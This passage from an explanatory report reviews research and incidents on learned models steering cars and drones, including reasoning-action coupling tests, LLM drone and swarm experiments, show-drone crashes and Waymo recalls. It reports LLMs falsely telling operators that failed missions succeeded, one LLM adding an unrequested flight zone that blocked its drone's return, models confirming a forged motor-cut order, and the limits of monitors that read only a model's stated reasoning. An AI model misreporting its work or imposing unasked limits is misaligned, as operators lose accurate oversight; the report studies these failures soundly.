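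When a driving model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows down, the sentence looks like the reason. It may not be. Let o be the camera images and other inputs, z the written reasoning and a the path. Foutter and colleagues write the model's calculation as:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The model writes its reasoning from the inputs, then plans a path from both the reasoning and the inputs. Because it can plan the path directly from the camera images, it can make little use of its written reasoning.

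In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how the models' reasoning affects their actions by changing the reasoning while keeping the images the same. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, using 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV. They deleted the reasoning in one test and reversed its decision in another, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

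They measured the average distance that the points on the path moved. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres.

| Model and dataset | Reasoning deleted | Decision reversed | Cameras blanked | Reversal as a share of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
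| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 | 8% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | about 0% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 19% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, and reversing its decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres. That is a substantial distance on a road, though blanking the cameras had a much larger effect.

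Because only the text changes, this method can show whether the text influences the path, but not whether that influence improves safety. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the text to "the path is clear", the safe response is to ignore the text, and a model whose path hardly changes may be doing so.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the direction given in each model's unedited reasoning matched the side on which its path ended. They matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes for AutoVLA, but in 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both no better than chance. The measure may be too strict on bends, where a car can move slightly left within its lane and still end up further to the right.

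AutoVLA's text thus described its path well but had little effect on it. The images and the navigation instruction can lead the model to the same decision in both its text and its path, so agreement between the two does not prove that one caused the other.

### Removing and adding objects

Manalu and colleagues next erased from the images objects named in the models' reasoning, such as a stopped truck, and ran three of the models again. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. No erased object appeared as still present in the new reasoning. This is good evidence that these models' statements about objects depend on the images, although it doesn't rule out other hallucinations.

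The path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that the car should nudge right because of a truck. After the truck was gone, it wrote that the car should nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Foutter and colleagues added a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Gemini created the images and judged whether each planner's reasoning and path responded suitably. To pass under the strictest score, a planner needed a suitable path and reasoning that correctly explained it. Their own planner, which they had trained for consistency, passed in 7.6% of scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5 passed in 4.6%.

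The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be chance. The planner's path alone was a suitable response in about 21 scenes, compared with ten for Alpamayo-1.5, which is stronger evidence that the planner reacted better to these hazards.

This experiment tests how a model reacts to a rare danger, which editing the reasoning text cannot do. But it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the reaction, because the added hazard changes the input to both the reasoning and the path. The models also planned only on recorded scenes, so none had to continue driving from where its planned path led. None had seen AI-generated images in training, and Foutter and colleagues treat the low scores as a rough indication, not a measure of driving ability.

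### Does reasoning improve driving?

Reasoning could help most in situations that are rare in the training data. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane, a model could first work out that the next lane is clear and that the car is allowed to enter it. This would give the model a basis for changing lanes even if no demonstration contained a fallen tree.

The evidence from Foutter and colleagues is favourable but indirect. They compared Alpamayo's performance on 200 scenes before and after training that improved its paths. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where an annotator also judged the reasoning to be better, but the paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or became worse.

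Training their own planner for consistency, rather than for accuracy alone, made its average path error on ordinary German scenes about 4% larger. In the scenes with added hazards, this version produced a path that suited the hazard about 21 times, compared with 16 for the version trained only for accuracy. Better reasoning may help with rare dangers while making paths slightly less accurate in ordinary scenes, though 66 scenes are too few to settle this.

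An earlier experiment suggests otherwise. Manalu and colleagues report that Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning, and that planning could remain strong without it. A clearer answer would require testing the same model in the same rare situations with its reasoning switched on and off, in a simulator that responds to its steering.

### Using the reasoning to diagnose a failure or monitor a car

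The part of a driving model that produces the car's path may make little use of the sentences the model writes about the scene, or of the information behind them. If a car hits a cyclist and its log contains the sentence "yield to the cyclist", an engineer could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model saw the cyclist and that the fault lies in the later calculation of the path. Retraining the model to write better sentences might also leave the dangerous path unchanged.

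The engineer can test the explanation by applying the methods of Manalu and colleagues to the recorded scene. If erasing the cyclist from the images leaves the path unchanged, the cyclist probably had little effect on it, whatever the model wrote. If editing the sentence changes the path, the sentence influenced it. These tests take longer than reading the log, but they directly measure effects on the path.

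A live monitor that checks only the reasoning has the same weakness. In the example with the added cyclist, it would have received "slow down" while the planned path sped up. Comparing the reasoning with the path would catch that case, but how useful such an alarm is depends on the model. An alarm for every mismatch between stated and planned direction would have sounded in 7% of the AutoVLA scenes above. For Alpamayo-1.5 it would have sounded in 54%, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

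Even a model whose text output always matches its planned path can miss a pedestrian, so a monitor also needs a separate source of sensor data.

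## What goes wrong when language models direct drones and swarms?

A driving VLA plans its car's path directly, whereas an LLM that directs drones usually chooses destinations and leaves the flying to a conventional autopilot. The autopilot keeps the drone stable while the LLM generates its reply, so a slow or wrong reply rarely makes a drone tumble, but it can still send a drone to the wrong place or leave two drones on the same course.

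### From a spoken mission to a flight

Suppose an operator says, "Inspect the warehouse roof and both car parks with three drones, and keep away from the school." Han, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of how operators assign work to drone fleets, describe the stages that such a request can pass through:

1. The LLM turns the words into a list of tasks and limits.
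2. The system gives each task to a drone, based on position and remaining battery.
3. It plans a route for each drone.
4. It sets departure times, so that two drones do not reach a crossing point together.
5. The autopilots fly the routes while software monitors progress.

A workable plan keeps every drone within its speed limit, battery range and permitted airspace. It also keeps any two drones i and k a minimum distance apart at every moment t:

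‖qᵢ(t) − qₖ(t)‖ ≥ d_min

Here q is a drone's position. Han and colleagues would let the LLM interpret the request and leave such calculations to conventional solvers. But a solver applies only the limits it receives, so if the LLM leaves out the school, the route can meet every listed limit and still cross the playground.

The LLM can also add a limit that nobody asked for. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a simulated case. A program called DroneServer passed the LLM's commands to a drone through MAVLink, the message format that open-source autopilots share. The LLM, GLM-4.7-Flash, had to fly the drone to a hospital and back. After reaching the hospital, it created and activated a permitted flight zone around the building. DroneServer then rejected every command that would have brought the drone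 home.

Heights are easy to misread because "20 metres" can mean above sea level or above the take-off point, and some software counts downwards as positive. Such mix-ups in DroneServer's own code turned "20 metres above home" into an underground target five times.

A battery limit can also fail without warning. DroneServer sends a drone home when the battery falls to 0.25, meaning 25%. One ArduPilot version reported a 77% charge as 77.0 instead of 0.77. Without a conversion, even a 5% charge would be read as 5.0, well above the limit, and the drone would not turn back. Ramos Silva and Burke found this error and added the conversion. They also found that the server could report a made-up charge of 10% when a battery was not calibrated, which influenced some LLMs' refusals to fly. The height and battery errors came from conventional code, so an LLM can reason correctly and still act on a false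 number.

### How far drones fly during one reply

Two drones fly straight at each other at 10 m/s each. If an LLM takes two seconds to reply, each drone covers 20 metres in that time and the gap between them shrinks by 40 metres. Drones that were 60 metres apart when the LLM received their positions are 20 metres apart when its command arrives. If both then brake at 5 m/s², each needs another 10 metres to stop, so they come to rest just as they touch. In general, the starting gap has to be larger than:

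D = (v₁ + v₂)·τ + v₁²/(2a) + v₂²/(2a)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds, τ is the delay and a is the braking rate.

The table applies this formula to delays from three sets of tests. Ramos Silva and Burke measured how long 11 LLMs took to decide on each step. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one LLM fly four drones using the drones' camera images. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) combined an LLM that plans formations with a conventional filter that prevents collisions.

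| Delay | What takes this long | Gap needed at 10 m/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | One cycle of the conventional filter (Shibu and colleagues) | 21 m |
| 0.65 s | Typical decision of the fastest LLM (Ramos Silva and Burke) | 33 m |
| 3.05 s | Typical decision of the slowest LLM (Ramos Silva and Burke) | 81 m |
| 7 s | One leading LLM choosing the next move of four drones (Park and colleagues) | 160 m |
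| 50 s | LLM planning a formation of 30 drones (Shibu and colleagues) | 1,020 m |

The drones in these tests mostly flew more slowly, so the distances illustrate the delays, not near misses. Because of these delays, collision avoidance has to run in fast software below the LLM, as it does in SkySim.

LLMs are also poor at timing. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds in 110 simulated flights, and only 26 came within two seconds of that. The hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and a quarter lasted 3.4 seconds or less. The LLMs had no clock, so they could let time pass only by sending another request, such as one for the drone's position. This would matter if one drone had to wait ten seconds for another to cross its path. A drone that left after 3.4 seconds and flew at 10 m/s would be 66 metres ahead of schedule.

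The situation can also change before a late command arrives. In one physical flight, DeepSeek V4 Pro sent a correct instruction to move, but the drone, whose performance had dropped because of heat, had begun to land by itself 0.67 seconds earlier. The server rejected the command.

### What a swarm adds

A larger swarm has many more pairs of drones that could collide. A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three drones, 45 for ten and 499,500 for a show with 1,000. Most pairs never come close to each other, but a new formation can send many drones through the same space at once.

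Drones can also work from inconsistent information. Suppose one drone takes off from a roof 15 metres high and another from the ground. An LLM orders the first to fly at 20 metres and the second at 35 metres to keep them 15 metres apart vertically. If each autopilot measures height from its own take-off point, both drones fly 35 metres above the ground with no vertical separation, even though each reports that it has followed its order.

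The third added risk is common-cause failure. Ten drones with separate batteries and motors may still share one LLM, one map and one radio channel, so one fault can affect all ten. Park and colleagues observed a simple form of this when they gave a single LLM the camera images from four drones and had it choose a movement for each. In 75% of its movement commands, Qwen3.5-27B gave all four drones the same image point and distance, although each camera showed a different scene. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 43%, and the leading commercial models in at most 5%.

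### Early tests of harmful instructions

In 2024, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, tested whether LLMs would write dangerous drone programs. They sorted the dangers into four categories:

- harm to people, such as flying into a crowd
- damage to objects, such as hitting a car
- attacks on infrastructure, such as a transmission tower
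- breaches of US aviation rules, such as flying near an airport

The benchmark has more than 400 instructions. Some are openly harmful, some are unintentionally dangerous, some break flight rules, and the rest are ordinary tasks that measure whether the LLM is useful. Two other LLMs judged each answer, and a simulator ran the code to check for collisions.

Of the seven models, GPT-3.5-turbo was among the most useful and the least safe. It scored 94% on ordinary flying tasks but 12.5% for recognising and refusing dangerous requests and 14% for avoiding collisions. CodeLlama-7B scored 55% and 99% on those two safety measures, but it was worse at writing working code and understanding instructions, so part of its high score for avoiding collisions may come from programs that never flew properly.

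Including examples of safe answers in the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal score to 87% and its collision score to 95%. Accidental dangers remained difficult, such as an instruction to take off, fly above a car and land. The instruction doesn't sound hostile, but a drone that lands straight away comes down on the car.

All seven models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The accidental cases remain more relevant, because the danger depends on what is below the drone, which may not be clear from the instruction alone.

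### The geofence test

Ramos Silva and Burke tested much newer models. They sent each LLM a short request in plain English, such as flying a square with 60-metre sides, and judged the result from flight data instead of the LLM's own report. Eleven models flew each mission five times on each of two simulated autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4.

One mission ordered the drone to fly 50 kilometres north, far outside its geofence, a boundary that the software stops it from crossing. The LLM declined the order in 48 of the 110 trials. In the other 62 it sent the command, but DroneServer blocked it before it reached the autopilot, so no drone left the permitted zone.

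They repeated this once with a physical drone in a netted outdoor cage, with a safety pilot ready to take over by radio. While the drone was in the air, the server received a target 30 metres outside the fence and rejected it. The drone held its position and then landed normally.

The result is good evidence that a conventional check can stop an out-of-bounds command, even when an LLM readily sends it. But it covers only a narrow kind of error. A target 50 kilometres away is easy to reject, and the fence contains no information about cranes, people or other drones inside it. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote both the server and its tests, and they caution that the safety results have had no outside adversarial review. A separate check that required the LLM to confirm dangerous commands was weaker, since some models confirmed a forged order to cut the motors.

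### Ordinary flights and false reports

The LLMs did well on most ordinary missions. On ArduPilot, eight of the 11 models completed at least 90% of six basic missions, and the weakest completed 76%. On PX4, seven reached 90%, and the weakest completed 60%. In a separate test, models from five companies each flew an unfamiliar mission on two physical drones. The mission was to take off, pick a direction with an imaginary die, move one metre and land. All ten combinations of model and drone succeeded within one to four attempts.

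Across all the experiments, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed. In the most common mistake, with 20 cases, the LLM sent the next command before the drone had arrived. It treated the server's acceptance of a movement command as confirmation that the drone had completed the movement. Another 16 failures came from a fault in the server, which reported missions as complete even though the drone had not flown them.

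In 62 of the 123 failures, the LLM reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In 30 of those cases it was repeating a false message from the server, so only about half of the false reports originated with the LLM. One LLM reported its mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point, where it should have been. An operator might notice such a discrepancy with one drone but would probably rely on the summary with 30.

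When the LLM had to supervise long survey missions, only three of nine flights succeeded. When the server managed the survey instead, a simulated drone completed it even though the program that started the mission was cut off for about four minutes.

One of the physical drones had a problem that better reasoning would not solve. Nearby electronics warmed the air-pressure sensor that measures height. When the propellers cooled the sensor at take-off, its height reading rose by 0.5 to 0.9 metres per degree, as if the drone were climbing. The autopilot descended to correct for this false climb, while every height display stayed steady. An LLM that reads those displays accurately still reports the wrong height, much as MCAS acted on a false angle reading.

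### Swarm missions in simulation

Swarms are harder to direct. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) connected LLMs to ten simulated drones through their Web-of-Drones system. The LLM read the drones' positions, sent commands and checked the results until it classified the mission as finished. The researchers ran each mission ten times with each of six models.

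In the formation mission, the drones had to form a star with 5 metres between them and then land. The planning tool assigned each drone a distant place in the star to make many paths cross. In the irrigation mission, the drones collected three humidity readings and one temperature reading. The LLM then had to switch on the water if the average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature was at least 30°C.

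| Model | Formation: successful runs, out of 10 | Irrigation: successful runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Drones collided three times in GPT-5.2's ten formation runs and twice in GLM-4.7's. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, caused many more collisions. Grok and Claude rarely caused any and failed mostly for other reasons, such as ending the mission while drones were still in the air. Iannoli and colleagues told the LLMs to avoid collisions, but they describe no filter that kept a minimum distance between drones. The drones' paths also crossed, which made the test harsher than most real missions.

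Leaving drones in the air was common in other tests too. In a mission to photograph an area, GPT-5.2 often sent the drones to the right places but did not land them and switch off their motors. Only two of ten runs counted as successes. If a drone is still hovering when the LLM stops issuing commands, it depends on its autopilot to respond when the battery runs low.

In the irrigation task, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each gathered all the readings in nine of ten runs but applied the rule correctly in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it should not have, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to water when it should have. A conventional program could apply this rule in one line of code. These models are no longer the newest, and ten runs leave wide uncertainty, so how the models rank matters less than the kinds of mistakes they made.

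### One pilot or a commander with four pilots

Park and colleagues found that the division of work can matter more than the choice of model. In their DroneCATS benchmark, an LLM sees the drone's camera image and chooses whether to fly towards a point, turn, pause to plan, or declare that it has arrived. With a single drone, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of ten models and succeeded in 64% of runs. It typically took 3.5 seconds to make a decision, and faster models did better when the target moved.

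Four drones then had to share a task, such as searching four corridors for the right sign. In one setup, a single LLM chose every movement of all four drones. In the other, the LLM acted as a commander and gave each drone a written order, and a separate copy of a faster model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, flew each drone.

| Model | Flying all four drones | Commanding four pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.0% | 93.3% |
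| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7% | 43.3% |

With a commander, the drones moved 29 times a minute instead of about eight, because the pilots did not have to wait for the commander before each move. The pilots also avoided the problem of identical commands, because each used its own camera to interpret its order.

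These percentages don't measure safety, because a run counts as a success if one drone declares that it has arrived close to a visible target, whatever the others do. The arrangement also creates new ways to fail. All four pilots are copies of one model, so they share its weaknesses, and the commander's information about the scene can be out of date when its order arrives. Park and colleagues report that flights with physical drones broadly matched the simulation, although delays and hardware limits mattered more in the physical flights.

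### Filters between the plan and the drones

SkySim prevents collisions without involving the LLM. When an operator asks for a circle, the LLM calculates a target position for each drone. Conventional software rejects targets outside a fixed box. The filter then calculates each drone's velocity 20 times a second from two parts. The first pulls the drone towards its target, and the second pushes it away from any neighbour closer than 0.8 metres:

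v = 1.0 · (target − position) + 2.0 · (0.8 − d) · n

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and n is the direction away from it. The result is capped at 0.5 m/s. Shibu and colleagues tested swarms of 3, 10 and 30 simulated drones. They told ten drones to converge on a single point, and told drones to swap places with those opposite them. No drones collided, even though some of the LLM's replies took more than 100 seconds.

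The formula does not guarantee this result. Each simulated drone has a radius of about 5.5 cm, so two drones touch when their centres are 11 cm apart. At that distance the push is 2.0 × (0.8 − 0.11) = 1.38 m/s. If each drone's target lies 2 metres further on, the pull towards it is 2 m/s, which is stronger than the push, so two drones that meet exactly head-on would collide. A small sideways offset usually prevents this, because the push then also moves them around each other. The simulation gave the filter perfect positions, whereas real measurements contain errors and arrive late. Shibu and colleagues have not yet tested SkySim on physical drones.

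SwarmGPT's filter looks ahead instead of reacting. Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *SwarmGPT*, used GPT-4 to design drone shows set to music. The LLM chooses target positions or ready-made movements, such as a spiral, for particular beats. Simple errors, such as a missing position or a movement that does not exist, go back to the LLM for correction. The filter then turns the design into paths that the drones can fly. At each time step it plans a short stretch of flight for each drone by solving:

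minimise Σ ( α·‖p⁽ᴰ⁾‖² + β·‖u⁽ᴰ⁾‖² )

where p is the planned position and u the position command. The superscript D means that the filter looks at how quickly these values change, so low totals belong to smooth paths. The numbers α and β set the weight of each part. The path must also meet several conditions:

- It starts at the drone's current position and speed.
- It passes through the planned positions at the planned times where this is possible.
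- It stays inside the flight area and within the drone's limits on speed and thrust.
- It stays outside an egg-shaped zone around the predicted position of each neighbour.

For a zone with half-width a and half-height b, the last condition is:

(Δx² + Δy²)/a² + Δz²/b² ≥ 1

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the distances between the two drones. A tall zone is useful because a drone's downward airflow disturbs anything below it. Suppose that a is 0.3 metres and b is 0.9 metres. Two drones side by side, 0.4 metres apart, score 0.16/0.09 = 1.8 and may stay there. If one is 0.6 metres directly below the other, the score is 0.36/0.81 = 0.4, and the filter has to move them apart. Each drone follows only the first step of its plan before the filter calculates a new one.

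Schuck and colleagues showed the system with up to 200 simulated and 20 physical drones. Jiao, Patel and colleagues (2023) report in *Swarm-GPT* that an earlier version had already flown at three live events. There the physical drones followed the simulated paths with a typical error of about 3 cm. This is encouraging evidence for letting an LLM design a flight that conventional software then corrects. But the condition covers only other members of the swarm, and it works only if the drones know their own positions.

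### Accidents with real drones

Show drones lost that knowledge at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026, and about 90 of up to 1,000 came down over Darling Harbour. *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026) quotes the operator, Skymagic, which counted 89 drones in the water. A harbour worker heard drones smash onto a concrete marina.

According to Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, Skymagic blamed an unexpected change in the radio-frequency environment, which it said made some drones' positions inaccurate. Those drones started their automatic landing procedure. The pilots then ordered the whole fleet to stop in the air and brought the unaffected drones home. The company said no drone crossed the show's safety boundary, and nobody reported an injury.

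The fallback thus worked as designed for each drone, but it put dozens of them into the water because one disturbance affected them all. Skymagic's explanation involves no learned model, but it is the operator's own account. iDNES.cz's *Diváci show v Sydney nevěřili svým očím* reports that Australia's transport safety bureau opened an investigation, while Bored Panda says only that the bureau was gathering information.

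On 21 December 2024, drones collided during a show in Orlando, Florida, and one of them seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the show's flight paths were out of alignment with the plan, and some drones had not received the correct launch settings. A conventional show program follows such settings exactly, so this accident resembles a specification error more than a misreading by a model.

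On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in quick succession. Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology, and it added visual inspections of the area for cranes. The NTSB opened an investigation. That two drones of the same type hit the same obstacle suggests a common cause, such as a map without the crane or a detection system that could not recognise it. The collisions alone do not show the cause or whether a learned model was involved.

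None of these accounts attributes an accident to an LLM or another generative model. That is weak evidence of safety, because few drones in public airspace receive commands from an LLM. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 59 pairings of an earlier drone system with a family of LLMs, and only nine of those pairings had flown a physical aircraft.

### Military swarms

Armed forces have started to use swarms whose drones divide up tasks among themselves. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. People selected the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. The report called the software AI, but that term does not show which parts were learned and which were conventional rules.

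Language models appear to be at an earlier stage. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing for a $100 million prize in a US military contest for software that turns spoken orders into commands for a drone swarm. The contest shows that the US military wants such a system, but it is not evidence that one works in combat.

In 2023, many news outlets wrongly reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator kept it from destroying its target. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Hamilton later told the society that he had misspoken. He had described a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

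## What has gone wrong with driverless cars on public roads?

Drones directed by an LLM are still rare, but driverless cars with learned models carry paying passengers every day. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). With that much driving, rare mistakes happen regularly, and in the United States many of them are recorded publicly.

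Most of these records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, which investigates defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates some of the same events to find their cause and recommend changes. In a recall, the company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually repairs it by sending new software to the cars, which may stay on the road. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) had to clarify this in a correction.

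The company writes its own recall report, so the report is good evidence that the company accepts a defect exists, but outsiders can't check the explanation of the cause. Waymo's reports identify the faulty component only as the automated driving system as a whole, so they don't show whether a learned model or a written rule failed.

### Water detected, but not avoided

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but drove on. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

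The car had at least some of the information it needed, so the main failure was in what it did next. Foutter and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a research model's written reasoning and its path.

Waymo does not explain why its software kept driving. The defect concerned only higher-speed roads, where a car that stops may be hit from behind, so the software may have given that danger too much weight. This is an inference, and even if it is correct, a learned model may not have been responsible. A conventional rule that compares the estimated water depth with a fixed limit could produce the same error if either number were wrong.

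On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from high-speed roads that were likely to flood. This first repair did not change how the cars assessed water on the road, and a permanent repair was still in development when Waymo filed its report in May.

Later that month, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo then paused its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Restrictions based on weather and maps can keep cars away from many floods, but not from places where water collects unexpectedly.

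### Closed freeway lanes

The car in San Antonio detected the hazard, but Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs that closed freeway ramps. They drove past the signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars in the Bay Area failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

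These two errors need different repairs. A car might approach a row of cones while a lorry drifts towards it from the next lane. If the software has not recognised the closure, it needs better detection. If it has recognised the closure but treats the lorry as the greater danger, engineers must instead change how it weighs the two hazards. Waymo's update addresses both problems. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is useful because the car does not have to be certain.

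One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). His account is consistent with a conflict between several hazards, but a passenger can't see what the software detected. In its report, Waymo mentions no collision in any of the 13 events but acknowledges that driving at speed through a construction zone makes one more likely.

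Seven cars made the error on one day and five on another, as one would expect when many cars run the same software and meet similar closures. It is unclear from these events whether the cars shared a learned weakness, a bad rule or missing map data. Shared software also let Waymo repair the cars quickly. It began the update on 16 June and had installed it in every affected car by 29 June.

Waymo also improved its information about planned closures. This gives a car a way to know about a closure without relying on its cameras, but the information doesn't cover cones that a road crew puts out without notice.

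### School buses and a repair that may not have worked

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo cars began to stop or slow down for such buses and then drive past them too early. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and its account is the most detailed of the three recalls:

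1. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way when it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, the system sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature then moved the car forward, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

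The existing feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing only the new predictions could easily have missed the problem. As with the Airbus rollback, an update to one part of a system exposed a danger in how that part worked with another.

A learned model may well have contributed, since Waymo uses one to predict the movements of other road users. But Waymo does not say whether engineers retrained a model or rewrote conventional code, and the feature that moved the car could have been an ordinary rule. The public record therefore supports the explanation that prediction and decision-making interacted badly, not that the car failed to detect a bus or hallucinated one.

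Waymo installed a repair in 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and of no collisions. But the Austin school district reported that one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025).

The district counted 19 violations by late November. It complained that five of them came after Waymo had assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some of the cars may not have received them yet.

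Later incidents are stronger evidence that the wider problem remained. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

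In this case the car first acted correctly, and the person then gave it a wrong answer. The software still contributed to the error, because it requested confirmation and then acted on the answer. Five other cars also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same error. This does not excuse the Waymo, but a count of violations means little without a comparable count for human drivers.

The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall's repair was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date of 17 November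 2025.

Most of the incidents came after the repair, so the violations continued, but the repair may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, whereas the query opened almost a year after it. In a hypothetical case with ten incidents a month before the repair and two a month afterwards, there would be 20 incidents in the first two months and 23 in the next eleven and a half. Most would come after the repair even though it had cut the monthly rate by 80%. The real rate would also depend on how far the cars drove and when schools were open.

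Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. NHTSA will have to find out whether the later incidents came from the original defect, wrong remote answers or something else.

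### A child hit near a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the crash from video. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the street between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

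The NTSB confirms that the Waymo was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, but gives no speed at impact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

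A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has about 18% of the energy it has at 14 mph ((6/14)² ≈ 0.18). If both speeds are right, fast braking probably spared the girl a worse injury.

But in the comparison, the human driver starts at the same speed as the Waymo, and NHTSA is asking whether that speed was appropriate. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful human driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

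A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With constant braking over a distance d, the speed at impact is:

v² = v₀² − 2ad

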